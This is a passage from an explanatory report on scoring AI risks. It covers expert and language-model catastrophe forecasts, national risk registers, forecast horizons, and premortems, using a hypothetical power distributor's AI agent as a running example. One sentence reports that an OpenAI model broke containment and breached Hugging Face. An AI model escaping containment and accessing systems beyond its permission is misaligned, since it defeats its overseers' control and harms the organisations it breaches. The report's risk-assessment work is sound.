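The study measures what experts believe, since nobody has been able to count catastrophes over many five-year periods with advanced AI. Neil Thompson, director of MIT FutureTech, told MIT Sloan that risks of this size would be intolerable in nuclear power and aviation. Aviation's limits apply to failure rates that engineers can partly test, but no such tests support the 21.5% estimate. Even so, if the experts were ten times too pessimistic, a 2% chance of a million deaths would still be far above what those industries accept. The comparison is weaker because of how the study defines a catastrophe, since a 2% chance of gradual financial losses would not cause the same alarm.

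Several features of the panel probably push the figures up. Its members are specialists in AI risk, who may have entered the field because they were worried, and volunteers may be more worried still. Each rated only the risks closest to their own work. They have no record as forecasters, and Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than good general forecasters do. (Some forecasting tournaments have produced much lower figures, though for far larger death tolls.)

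The five-level form may add its own upward bias. *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* reports five studies in which people who spread probability over a list of options tended towards equal shares. They seemed to start with the same figure for every option and then adjust too little. With five levels, the equal share is 20%, so an expert who believed the chance of catastrophe was 3% but moved only four-fifths of the way there from 20% would write down 6.4%.

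Such a drift could help explain why no risk, not even exposure to toxic content, fell to 5% or below. Two of the five studies found less of this bias among people who knew more about the subject, but another found it even in leading experts in decision analysis. The Delphi panel did not simply give each level an equal share, since that would produce a severity score of 3 and the top risks scored well above that. Researchers could measure the effect by giving half of a future panel a form with a different number of levels.

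Averages also hide disagreement. If eight experts say 2% and two say 42%, the average is 10%, though none of them gave that figure. One panel member put the chance of catastrophe from governance failure at 40%. Saeri and colleagues found that experts disagreed most about the extremes, especially for dangerous capabilities, misalignment and power centralization, which have no historical precedent to base estimates on. The experts did not resolve these disagreements during the Delphi rounds.

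The figures could also be too low by now, because the last round closed in November 2025. In July 2026, according to Axios, an OpenAI model broke containment and breached the AI platform Hugging Face. Nobody knows how that would have changed the panel's scores.

### Who is in danger and who should act

The experts also rated seven groups on five-point scales for vulnerability to each risk and responsibility for dealing with it. They judged AI users and the wider public highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly all the risks, but at most moderately responsible. They assigned responsibility mainly to the developers of general-purpose models and to governments, regulators and standards bodies.

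This kind of gap is normal. Airline passengers suffer most in a crash, but nobody expects them to inspect the engines. Law and liability make aircraft manufacturers pay for failures. MIT argues that such mechanisms are new or missing for AI, so a developer that slows down for safety bears the cost while others get much of the benefit.

The experts agreed most about the extremes. They reached consensus in 81% of cases where the typical rating was "extremely vulnerable", but in only 14% where it was "moderately vulnerable". They also debated what responsibility means. One compared regulators to judges, who are not to blame for the crimes that come before them. Another argued that companies deploying AI should bear the main responsibility for privacy, because they choose the vendor, decide what data to send and deal directly with the customer.

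The distributor is a deployer, a group with moderate to high responsibility across many risks. Its customers are the "affected stakeholders", who did not choose the agent and cannot easily switch to another distributor. The company should not leave safety to its vendor just because developers scored high on responsibility, since the vendor does not decide how many engineers the company keeps.

### Using the scores in a real assessment

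The 21% figure covers all AI systems worldwide and harms far larger than a city without power, so the distributor should not copy it into its matrix as the likelihood of a cyberattack. The 12% figure is also not the company's residual risk after safeguards, because it depends on efforts by governments and organisations everywhere.

A low rank is no reason to drop a risk either. Overreliance and unsafe use came only 20th of 24 by severity, but an engineer who approves the agent's requests without reading them could cause both the live-line accident and a much larger failure. The study's sector ratings are too coarse to correct for this, because they put utilities in the same group as shops and warehouses. (The experts named information, finance and national security as the most vulnerable sectors.)

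The scores work better as a reason to review the portfolio. If specialists are worried about AI-assisted cyberattacks and the distributor has only one attack scenario, its staff should write more, including some where attackers use AI systems the company does not own. The reasons in the experts' comments are often more useful for this than the percentages. One comment describes criminals using AI to target a person with privileged access to critical infrastructure. The distributor can turn this into a scenario about its own control room.

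The company can also use this method. Eight or ten people from the control room, the security team and the vendor could spread 100 points over severity levels for each scenario, read one another's anonymous reasons and then answer again. They should state whether a loss means one event or a five-year total, keep deaths and money on separate scales, and give the board the range of answers as well as the average. If one engineer puts the blackout at 30% and everyone else puts it at 1%, the board needs to hear that engineer's reason before it votes.

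## Two, ten and twenty-five years ahead: how scores change with the horizon

The Delphi panel scored every risk over the five years to 2030. The electricity distributor's agent may run for much longer, and its risks won't all grow at the same rate. A board that wants scores for several dates can ask for a separate judgement for each date or calculate one score from another. Calculation is quicker, but it depends on an assumption that is often wrong.

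### One danger over three periods

The assumption is that a scenario has the same chance, *h*, of happening in every year. The chance of getting through one year without it is then 1 − *h*, and the chance of getting through *T* years is (1 − *h*)ᵀ. So the chance that it happens at least once by year *T* is:

1 − (1 − *h*)ᵀ

The formula also works in reverse. If the chance over *T* years is *P*, the yearly chance is 1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/*T*). The live-line accident, at 30% over ten years, has a yearly chance of about 3.5%. Here are the distributor's three scenarios at three horizons, with two versions of the blackout.

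| Scenario | Two years | Ten years | Twenty-five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live-line accident | 7% | 30% | 59% |
| Heatwave attack | 4% | 18% | 40% |
| Lost-skills blackout, same chance every year | 0.6% | 3% | 7% |
| Lost-skills blackout, no chance for five years and a constant chance afterwards | 0% | 3% | 11% |

The two blackout rows have the same figure, 3%, only at ten years. The second row is more realistic because, for the first few years, the company will still employ people who can switch circuits by hand. Someone who saw only the 3% could not tell which row it came from, and would need to know why the danger exists before adjusting the figure for another date.

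The 25-year column has a different weakness. Almost anything that can recur becomes likely over a long enough period, so the accident and the attack would both end up in the top band of many matrices. The 59% chance of an accident also applies only if the distributor keeps working in the same way for 25 years, but it will have replaced the agent by then, perhaps several times.

### The UK register: two years for attacks, five for accidents

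The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is the public version of an internal assessment of the most serious risks to the country. It contains 87 separate risks and 8 linked scenarios, which officials place on a five-by-five matrix. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), also from the UK Government, explains the method.

The likelihood bands are under 0.2%, 0.2% to 1%, 1% to 5%, 5% to 25%, and over 25%. Each boundary is five times the one below it, and this logarithmic spacing avoids some of the worst faults of a matrix. Impact runs from "minor" to "catastrophic" and depends on the most severe consequences across seven dimensions, including human welfare, essential services and the economy. The guide gives no figures for "catastrophic". In the 2023 edition, the band started at 1,000 deaths or costs in the tens of billions of pounds, according to ITPro's *Threat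 of cyber attacks to national security*.

Officials score a *reasonable worst-case scenario*, the worst plausible version of an event, excluding highly unlikely extremes. For a pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen, they assume that up to half the population falls ill with symptoms. They rate the impact of this scenario as catastrophic and its likelihood at 5% to 25%.

A hospital can plan for a definite scenario like this more easily than for a range of possible pandemics. But the likelihood applies only to the version officials chose, and milder versions are more likely. The distributor's 18% is for a heatwave attack that kills 80 people. If its staff chose an attack that kills 2,000 as the reasonable worst case, they might put the likelihood at 1%, and readers of the register would learn nothing about the smaller attack, which is much more likely. Somebody also has to decide how severe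 a scenario can be and still count as "plausible", and experts on extreme AI risks disagree about that.

Officials assess the accidents and natural hazards in the register over five years but malicious risks over only two, because malicious threats can change much more quickly. This is sensible for planning, but it makes the two kinds of risk harder to compare. The heatwave attack has a yearly chance of 2%, so its two-year likelihood is 4%, in the 1% to 5% band. A storm with the same yearly chance has a five-year likelihood of almost 10%, one band higher. The storm therefore appears more likely on the grid, although the two are equally likely in any given year.

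The government used to judge every risk over two years. A House of Lords committee on risk planning and the Royal Academy of Engineering both criticised that period as too short. The Academy, which reviewed the method for the government, also wanted officials to consider several scenarios for each risk instead of a single worst case. The five-year period for accidents and hazards partly addresses the first criticism. The second still partly applies, because the 2026 guide describes only one reasonable worst case per risk.

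### Slow risks without scores

The register covers *acute* risks, which are sudden events that need an emergency response. The government classes the growing impact of AI as a *chronic* risk, a long-term problem that gradually weakens the economy, security or way of life. AI still affects the register indirectly, because officials responsible for an acute risk have to show how chronic risks could make it worse. The guide's example is AI making cyberattacks faster and easier to launch.

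The UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025, covers 26 of these slow risks. It has no matrix or probabilities, on the grounds that probabilistic assessment is less effective for systemic, lasting risks. The AI entry instead describes short-term trajectories and longer-term uncertainties. In the short term, easier access to AI could help less skilled attackers. In the longer term, AI might displace many workers, and an arms race between countries might make international agreement on misuse harder.

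The analysis also describes a workshop method for organisations. A group picks several chronic risks, perhaps at random, and writes short scenarios that combine them. It keeps the most challenging scenario and works through the consequences after one year, two to three years, three to five years and five to twenty years. Finally, it chooses three interventions to work on first.

This method suits the distributor well. The 26 risks include the impact of AI, skills shortages, and the dominance of a few technology companies. A group that combined these three could identify the lost-skills blackout in an afternoon. People looking for sudden events could easily miss it, because the only change for eight years is that engineers leave.

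Without scores, nobody can use the analysis to rank the 26 risks or to compare one of them with a flood. The blackout also belongs in both documents, since it has a chronic cause and an acute result. The distributor could keep one entry for it that describes how the cause develops and gives a likelihood at each date.

### AI is 8th, 30th or 5th

The World Economic Forum, which runs the annual Davos meeting, asks about three horizons in one survey. Its *Global Risks Report 2026* uses answers from 1,302 people, collected in August and September 2025. About 38% worked in business and 24% in academia, and more than half lived in Europe or North America.

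Respondents considered 33 global risks, including "adverse outcomes of AI technologies", which ranked 8th for 2026, 30th over two years and 5th over ten years. No other risk rose as far between the two-year and ten-year lists.

Respondents answered one question about 2026 and a different one about the longer horizons, so the apparent drop in concern about AI after 2026, before it rises again, may not reflect a change in what they expected. For 2026, each person picked the one risk most likely to cause a material global crisis. About 4%, or roughly 50 people, chose AI, which put it in 8th place. For the longer horizons, 1,105 people rated the severity of risks from 1 to 7, and the Forum averaged the scores. A risk that a small group fears intensely and most people consider minor can rank high on the first question and low on the second.

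The World Economic Forum suggests that respondents saw AI risks as still distant, or as part of more immediate risks such as armed conflict and misinformation. If the second explanation is right, AI's 30th place partly reflects how the Forum divided its list. Misinformation came second over two years, and AI produces a good deal of it.

The survey asked about "likely impact (severity)", not likelihood, so AI's 5th place does not mean that respondents thought an AI disaster probable by 2036. A risk's rank can also change because other risks move. Geoeconomic confrontation, which includes sanctions and tariffs, fell from 1st on the two-year list to 19th on the ten-year list, and this raised every risk it fell below by one place. Such shifts don't fully explain AI's rise, because its severity score also increased by more than most. The survey is useful to the distributor mainly as a warning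 that a two-year list can leave out a risk that the same people would put near the top of a ten-year list.

### From 0.3% by 2030 to 2% by 2050

The Forecasting Research Institute asks a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with an exceptional record in forecasting) for probabilities, and also surveys the public. In a round that ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, it asked for the probability that an AI-related catastrophe will kill more than a tenth of the world's population within five years, which would be over 800 million people at today's population.

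The median expert put the chance at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). The second figure is nearly seven times the first, so the danger may seem to grow steeply after 2030. But the second period is also much longer. From the middle of the survey there were about 4.6 years to the end of 2030 and 24.6 years to the end of 2050, which gives these yearly chances:

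- By 2030: 1 − 0.997^(1/4.6) = 0.065%, or about 1 in 1,500.
- By 2050: 1 − 0.98^(1/24.6) = 0.082%, or about 1 in 1,200.

These are nearly the same. If the yearly chance stayed at 0.065%, the chance by 2050 would be 1.6%, and with figures this small, rounding could account for part of the gap between that and 2%. But the UK register's bands put 0.3% in the second-lowest row and 2% in the row above. Two officials who agreed about the danger could therefore rate it differently because one was thinking about 2030 and the other about 2050.

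A nearly constant yearly rate is surprising for a technology that is changing so fast. Perhaps the experts think that more powerful AI and better safeguards will roughly cancel out, or perhaps many of them picked a small round number for each date without comparing the two. We can't tell from the medians, because the expert with the median answer for 2030 may not be the one with the median answer for 2050. An easy check would be to convert each expert's answers to yearly chances and show them the result. The distributor can do the same with its own staff.

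### Asking language models for the forecast

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, a public dashboard of forecasts by language models. At launch it used GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5, chosen for their high scores on an index of AI capabilities. Each model chooses its own web searches, reads the sources and submits probabilities with a short rationale. The dashboard shows the median of the four models' forecasts and updates every week.

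AIRO's main question is close to the expert panel's. It is about the chance that AI will be the proximate cause of a catastrophe, defined as an event that kills at least 10% of the global population. The first results were 0.01% within 12 months, 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The experts had given 5% for 2100. Here are both sets of forecasts as approximate yearly chances.

| Period | Expert panel | AIRO |
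|---|---|---|
| Date of forecast to end of 2030 | 0.065% | 0.11% |
| 2031 to 2050 | 0.086% | 0.29% |
| 2051 to 2100 | 0.062% | 0.14% |

The models' forecasts imply that the danger more than doubles after 2030 and then halves after 2050, which is hard to see in the original percentages. Individual models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra).

One reason to take these numbers seriously is that an AI model matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's benchmark, in July 2026. AIRO can also ask models about many more dates and levels of harm than a human panel would tolerate, and it can ask them conditional questions. When AIRO asked each model to assume that AI capabilities six months later would be at the 75th percentile of the model's own forecast, its estimate of the risk of a catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of about 1.4.

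But a benchmark can score only questions that already have answers, so nobody can score a 2050 forecast for another 24 years. The four models also aren't independent experts, because OpenAI and Anthropic made all of them and trained them on much of the same human writing.

Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models for the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity, without specifying a date. Their answers were similar, with a median of 10% and the middle 90% between 3.5% and 15.8%. When 1,321 AI researchers answered the same question, the middle 90% of their answers ranged from 0% to 70%. The models referred to surveys, experts or forecasters in 18% of their explanations, and Kauk considers it unlikely that they had formed an independent judgement.

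AIRO's models can search the web, so they may well find the expert panel's results before making their own forecasts. They evidently don't just copy the panel, since their figure for 2050 is three times as high. But if the two sets of forecasts converge in future, that will be only weak evidence that either is right.

### Why two groups of experts are 70 times apart

The Delphi panel gave dangerous AI capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. This is about 70 times the forecasting panel's 0.3% for almost the same period.

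Different definitions of a catastrophe probably explain most of the gap. In the Delphi study, a catastrophe meant a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or a comparable harm of another kind, while the forecasting panel's event requires over 800 million deaths. The forecasting panel also answered a question with a much lower threshold, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The superforecasters' median was 70% and the public's was 35%.

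The experts gave even odds that such an event, if it happened at all, would come by 2035, and a one-in-four chance that it would come by 2031. If the second figure also assumes that the event happens before 2050, the overall chance by 2031 is about 0.62 × 0.25, or 16%. So the same panel's estimate for roughly the same date rises from 0.3% to 16% when the threshold for harm falls. The 16% figure is not far from the Delphi figure, although a threshold of 50 deaths is lower than the Delphi study's.

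How the two groups reported their results also matters. The Delphi study published averages, while the forecasting panel published medians, which a few very high answers hardly affect. In the survey of AI researchers that Kauk used for comparison, the same answers to one question gave a median of 5% and an average of 16.2%. The Delphi form's five levels of harm may also have raised the answers.

The choice of experts also greatly affects a panel's result. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an earlier project in which the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group, all specialists, gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, while the sceptical group, mainly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. These estimates differ by a factor of more than 160, even though both groups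 were judging the same event by the same date.

The 62% is the most relevant of these numbers for the distributor, because forecasters explaining what kind of event they had in mind most often mentioned cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. The figure is worldwide and doesn't estimate any one company's chance, but a power company has little reason to assume it is not exposed.

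### How a horizon goes out of date

A ten-year score depends on an assumption about how fast AI will improve, and that assumption can change within months. The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, published three updates in 2026 that illustrate this.

In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) estimated in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Kokotajlo's median estimate had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had moved only slightly earlier and that they felt somewhat more confident in them.

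Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) sharply shortened their forecasts on 10 November in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown, they now expect 2027 to bring a more advanced milestone, AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected this milestone soonest, gave only a 50% chance of reaching it before 2029. The forecasting group Sentinel also shortened its forecast in November.

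The AI Futures Project made this change mainly because of a new estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself caused around 80% of the acceleration. METR would not be surprised by any speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times, and Lifland and colleagues warn that they wrote quickly and may have made modelling errors.

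Other forecasters expect a much slower pace. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives a median probability of 80% that artificial general intelligence will exist before 2100. If it does, the median expert expects it in 2050. The definitions differ, but not enough to explain a gap of more than 20 years.

The choice between these views directly affects risk scores. The expert panel also made separate forecasts of an AI-related catastrophe for slow and rapid progress by 2030. "Slow" means that AI is only a capable assistant, while "rapid" means that it can match or surpass the best people at cognitive and physical tasks.

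| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| No assumption | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The Forecasting Research Institute describes the difference between slow and rapid progress as roughly fivefold, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 it is more than twelvefold. The 2030 score is the most sensitive to the pace of progress, so it goes out of date first. A board persuaded by the November forecasts would have good reason to move from the middle row to the bottom one. Its 2030 figure would then more than triple, even though no expert had changed their mind about how dangerous rapid progress would be.

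Something similar could happen to the distributor. The more realistic version of the blackout scenario assumes that enough engineers can still switch by hand for the first five years. If the agent improves faster than expected, managers may let those engineers go after two years. If the yearly chance of the scenario once they leave is unchanged, its likelihood rises from zero to nearly 2% over five years, and from 3% to almost 5% over ten.

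Reviewing the portfolio on a fixed date may be too slow to catch this. In the summer of 2025, the World Economic Forum's respondents ranked AI 30th among risks over the next two years, and a company that relied on that ranking until the next edition would have missed a year of rapid change. The UK plans to publish its next analysis of chronic risks before the end of the current Parliament, which can last until 2029. The distributor should write the date and the assumed pace of progress beside every score. It should also review the scores after specific events. For example, it could review the blackout scenario whenever the vendor replaces the model, or when fewer than 20 engineers have switched circuits by hand in the past year.

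### Do distant risks distract from present ones?

People who worry about AI disagree about which horizon deserves the most attention. The argument has intensified since several executives supported slowing AI development for safety reasons, according to the Associated Press's *A Look at AI Doomsday Scenarios* (2026).

Critics of the long view point out that attention and money are limited and that AI is already hurting people. Saeri and colleagues name privacy violations, discriminatory outputs and deepfake fraud as harms that happen daily. Investigators can count the victims of a fraud and find out whether a remedy works, but they can't do this for a catastrophe in 2050.

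Ranking risks by expected deaths makes the problem worse, because it nearly always puts the most extreme scenario first, however weak the evidence for it. A 0.3% chance of 800 million deaths comes to 2.4 million expected deaths, a total that almost no present harm from AI could match. If the true chance is a hundredth of that, the total is still 24,000.

One reply is that some precautions are cheap only if people take them early. Paying a hand-switching team and running regular drills costs the distributor much less than rebuilding the team in year eight, possibly while every neighbouring company is rebuilding its own. Waiting for better evidence is reasonable when a decision is easy to reverse, but a company that dismisses the last people with a skill can't easily undo it.

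Many safeguards also work at more than one horizon. A physical lock that stops the agent from closing a circuit protects the crew working on it this year, and would still protect them from a much more capable agent in ten years. The UK government similarly prepares for consequences that many risks share, such as the loss of essential services. But this isn't true of every safeguard. An audit for unfair treatment of poor districts does little to prevent a regional blackout, and a team that switches circuits by hand does nothing for a customer whose data has leaked. At some point the audit and the team will compete for the same budget.

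Urgent risks can also distract people from slower ones. In the World Economic Forum's survey, every environmental risk received a lower two-year severity score than the year before, as respondents turned to trade conflicts and the economy. The same respondents still took the slower dangers seriously, putting environmental risks in the top three places over ten years. Companies face similar pressure to focus on the near term, because a manager who will change jobs in three years has little to gain from preventing an accident in year eight.

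The distributor's expected deaths depend heavily on the horizon. This table uses the later-starting version of the blackout and a toll of 3,000 deaths.

| Scenario | Expected deaths over two years | Expected deaths over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Live-line accident | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Heatwave attack | 3 | 14 |
| Lost-skills blackout | 0 | 90 |

A director who looks two years ahead will spend the whole safety budget on the attack and the accident, while one who looks ten years ahead will want to spend most of it on the blackout. Even if they agree on every probability, they may still argue about the budget because they disagree about how far ahead the company is responsible for planning.

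The claim that distant risks are a distraction is fairly weak for a single company with one portfolio. Its board can see both columns, fund the work-record checks that protect crews this year, and keep the last engineers who can switch by hand. The claim is stronger in national politics, where a law on future catastrophes may take parliamentary time needed for a law on fraud. Even there, calling a danger "long-term" is only a forecast of when it will arrive, and the AI Futures Project moved one of its own forecasts by more than a year between August and November.

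## Imagining failure before launch: premortems and nightmare scenarios

An estimate of how likely a failure is in year eight is useful only if somebody has first pictured what could go wrong that year. A team seeking approval for a project seldom does this. It has spent months working out how the project will succeed, and it feels confident partly because nobody has tried to describe the project failing. A board can easily mistake this false hope for the confidence of a team that has imagined several disasters and changed its plan. The board can tell the two apart only by asking which failures the team considered.

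Two common errors keep people falsely hopeful. *Optimism bias* is the tendency to think that bad outcomes are less likely than they are, especially for oneself. The *planning fallacy* is the tendency to underestimate how long a task will take, even when similar tasks have overrun before. In a 1994 study, the psychologists Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked students when they would finish their theses. On average, the students predicted 34 days and took 56. Even when asked to assume that everything would go as badly as it possibly could, they predicted an average of only 49 days. So the worst case a team plans for may be milder than what normally happens.

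Telling people about these errors may not be enough. *Is knowledge the key?* (2021) reports a pilot experiment on design decisions in software teams, in which a simple presentation about biases did not help the teams overcome them. The researchers suggested changing how meetings are run instead, for example by having anyone who proposes a solution name at least one drawback.

### A premortem at the electricity distributor

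The psychologist Gary Klein argues in *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007) that many projects fail because people who know about a weakness are reluctant to mention it during planning. In a premortem, the leader announces that the project has already failed and asks what went wrong, instead of asking what might go wrong as in an ordinary review. Because everyone has been asked to explain the failure, an engineer who raises doubts no longer looks disloyal.

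The best time for this is when an organisation has nearly made a decision but has not committed itself, according to Sookocheff, in *The Premortem*. For the electricity distributor, that means before it signs the contract for the agent. The exercise would go like this:

1. The project manager explains the plan to about ten people, including a control-room engineer, a crew supervisor, a security analyst, a personnel officer and somebody from the vendor. NWS's *The Pre-Mortem*, a handout for the US National Weather Service based on Klein's 2003 book, allows about an hour.
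2. The leader says that the project has failed spectacularly. In the Weather Service's version, the leader pretends to see this in a crystal ball, and the disaster is so embarrassing that the team members no longer speak to one another.
3. Everybody spends a few minutes alone writing down every reason they can think of, including the ones they would normally be too polite to mention.
4. Each person reads out one reason, starting with the project manager, and the group keeps going round until it has recorded them all.
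5. After the meeting, the project manager goes through the list and looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

In Sookocheff's version of the leader's speech, the disaster comes one year after the decision. That would suit a product launch, but nobody at the distributor would think of the lost-skills blackout, which takes years to develop. The leader could instead ask some people to imagine a failure in two years, others in five and the rest in ten. Here are three reasons for the failure that they might write down, with what the company could do about each.

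| What went wrong | Change to the plan | Early sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| **Crew supervisor, two years:** crews stopped phoning in because an app was supposed to report their position, and the app had no signal in the valleys. | The agent cannot close a circuit until the crew confirms by radio. | Work records arrive more than ten minutes late. |
| **Control-room engineer, five years:** during a storm, a manager turned off the step where an engineer confirms each switching action, and nobody turned it back on. | The step comes back on automatically after 12 hours. | The step is off for more hours each month. |
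| **Personnel officer, ten years:** no young engineers wanted to join the hand-switching team, and its last members retired within a year of one another. | The company trains two new members every year. | The team's average age rises. |

The last two rows are about the company's own safeguards. When the staff rated residual risk, they assumed these safeguards would work. The people who would have to operate them can say how the safeguards might fail.

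None of the three reasons is a full scenario yet. Before scoring the personnel officer's reason, the staff would have to describe how it leads to the faulty update, the weeks without power and the deaths.

Klein describes a premortem on software for planning military air campaigns. A team member who had said nothing during a long kickoff meeting pointed out that one algorithm would take hours to run on some of the laptops in the field. The developers had a much faster shortcut that they had been reluctant to mention, and the project later succeeded. The story is encouraging, but it comes from the method's inventor, and an ordinary test on one of the laptops might also have found the problem.

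In the last step, a project manager who reviews the list alone can quietly drop the reasons that threaten the project, so a second person should check for omissions. Miller and Rosenblum (2017), who have used premortems in government, warn that the results may leak and undermine support for a plan, so they ran theirs quietly, in a trusted group and without a written record. That may encourage honesty, but it leaves nothing for a risk register or for a later board that wants to know what the group feared. The distributor could record every reason and leave out the names.

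A premortem held before launch will also go out of date. *Team Performance and Reducing Risk* (Dickinson, 2018) proposes repeating the exercise halfway through a project, as a "midmortem". The proposal draws on a study of eight task groups, which were most open to changing their methods at about the midpoint. Dickinson's own evidence is feedback from 14 business students, which shows only that they found the idea sensible. An agent that runs for years has no obvious midpoint, but the distributor could hold a second premortem just before it dismisses any engineers.

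### What the experiments measured

Articles about premortems often repeat the claim that the method makes people 30% better at predicting problems. The claim comes from a 1989 paper by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. Klein describes the result as a 30% gain in people's ability to "correctly identify reasons for future outcomes". But as Collins points out in *The premortem*, the experimenters counted reasons and did not assess their quality. People who treated an event as certain gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who treated it as merely possible. If the distributor's staff would normally list 10 reasons, they might list 13, and the extra three could be excellent or silly. The longer list is still useful because someone can remove the weak reasons.

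Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence*, tested the method on a plan for dealing with H1N1 flu. They assigned 178 university students to one of five conditions: a premortem, a list of pros and cons, a list of cons only, a general critique, or a control condition. Collins reports that the premortem lowered confidence in the plan about twice as much as either kind of list. When the students then suggested solutions, confidence rose most in the premortem group.

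Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident before. The experiment did not test whether the flu plan would have worked, so it can't show that the premortem group's judgement was more accurate. The recovery in confidence is also hard to interpret. Perhaps the students had fixed real weaknesses, or perhaps imagining disaster for an hour leads people to feel, wrongly, that they have dealt with the danger.

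Thinking about the future does not lower confidence by itself. Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, gave 53 students a university's plan for responding to a possible security breach. Some imagined that the plan had completely failed, some that it had completely succeeded, and the rest did an unrelated task. Only the students who imagined failure differed in confidence from those who did the unrelated task. In a second experiment, with 43 students, group and individual premortems lowered confidence by similar amounts. This suggests that the distributor could collect reasons for failure from night-shift staff who can't attend the meeting, though with so few students the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

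The best evidence on quality comes from a study by Gallop and colleagues, which Collins and Dickinson describe. The researchers put 101 experienced managers and engineers into teams of four to six. Fifty-one people used the premortem and 50 used brainstorming. Each team had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to add a new kind of fuse to a torpedo. A panel of senior academics, who did not know which technique each team had used, then scored every risk for creativity and plausibility.

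The premortem teams found more risks that scored well on both. Because the scenario came from a real project, the panel could also check whether teams had foreseen the serious problems that the original planners missed. The premortem teams did better at this too. These results measure what the distributor needs much more closely than a confidence rating does. They are limited, though, because the 101 people made up only about 20 teams, all working on the same torpedo. Dickinson also reports an experiment with 111 auditors in which a premortem produced more and better ideas about possible fraud than brainstorming did.

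*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports the least favorable results, from three pre-registered studies and a pilot with 2,345 people in total. Participants predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set health goals or solved anagrams. Imagining failure made them less confident, especially compared with imagining success. But it led them to blame more of the failure on things outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck, and did not affect whether they took action to improve their results.

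The distributor could easily make the same mistake, because its staff would be much more comfortable blaming an attacker, a heatwave or the vendor than writing "we dismissed the engineers to meet a savings target". The leader can correct for this by telling everybody to include at least one decision that the company made. The bias may be weaker in a team than in Gandhi's studies, where people were explaining their own failures, because a crew supervisor may be happy to blame head office. The lack of action is the more serious finding, because a premortem prevents nothing unless somebody changes the plan. Every reason that the company accepts therefore needs an owner and a deadline.

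### Naming a company's ethical nightmares

A premortem helps a team find ways a project could fail, but some projects do harm while meeting all their targets. Reid Blackman, a philosopher who advises companies on the ethics of technology, has a method that can also find these harms. In his 2023 Harvard Business Review article, *How to Avoid the Ethical Nightmares of Emerging Technology*, he urges companies to name their "ethical nightmares", the outcomes they must not bring about, then build the resources to avoid them and train their people to use those resources.

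Blackman prefers nightmares to statements of values because a sentence like "we value fairness" gives staff very little guidance on what to do. Suppose the distributor instead writes down a nightmare in which the agent learns from complaints which homes to reconnect first. Elderly people who don't use the complaints app wait longest, and nobody notices for three winters. Meanwhile, the average outage gets shorter every year, and the project manager gets a bonus. People running a premortem could miss this scenario because they start by imagining that the project has failed, and judged by its targets, this one would have succeeded.

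The description also shows which resources the company lacks. It needs a monthly table of waiting times by age and district, and someone with the authority to change the agent's priorities. Dispatchers need training to recognise the pattern and know whom to tell. A board can check each of these before launch, which it can't do with a commitment to fairness.

Blackman supports the method with argument and his experience with companies, so the evidence for it is weaker than for the premortem. The word "nightmare" may also lead managers to focus on whatever would most embarrass the company. Blame for the lost-skills blackout would be spread across several distributors and a vendor, so each of them might leave the scenario off its list. A company can guard against this by considering who would be hurt before it considers blame.

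### Thinking about what is possible

The sociologist Lee Clarke defends this kind of imagination in *Worst Cases* (2006). He argues that people should think about what is possible as well as what is probable, which he calls "possibilistic" thinking. Organisations often end a discussion by saying that an accident is extremely unlikely, before anyone asks what it would do to the people nearby.

This argument is strongest for scenarios whose probabilities are hardest to estimate. The distributor's 3% for the lost-skills blackout is a guess that nobody can check, but the company can find out quite accurately what three weeks without power would do. It can ask the hospital how many days of generator fuel it stores and the water company which pumps have backup power. The answers are useful whether the true figure is 3% or 0.3%, and they would also help after an ice storm or a cyberattack.

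Clarke's earlier book, *Mission Improbable* (1999), is about "fantasy documents", official plans for disasters that the organisation couldn't control. The distributor could write one without realising it. Its emergency plan might rely on borrowing engineers from neighbouring companies, which would work in an ordinary storm but not in the lost-skills blackout, when the neighbours have dismissed their engineers too. Somebody has to imagine the whole scenario, including what the neighbours are doing, to see that the plan would fail.

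*Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Avin, 2024) takes a similar view of AI in general. It reviews ways of exploring AI's future, from novels to expert surveys, and finds none that can reliably predict it. They can still widen the range of futures people consider, which leaves fewer surprises. Avin sees most promise in workshops and role-plays, provided they are realistic and draw on data.

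### How worst cases mislead

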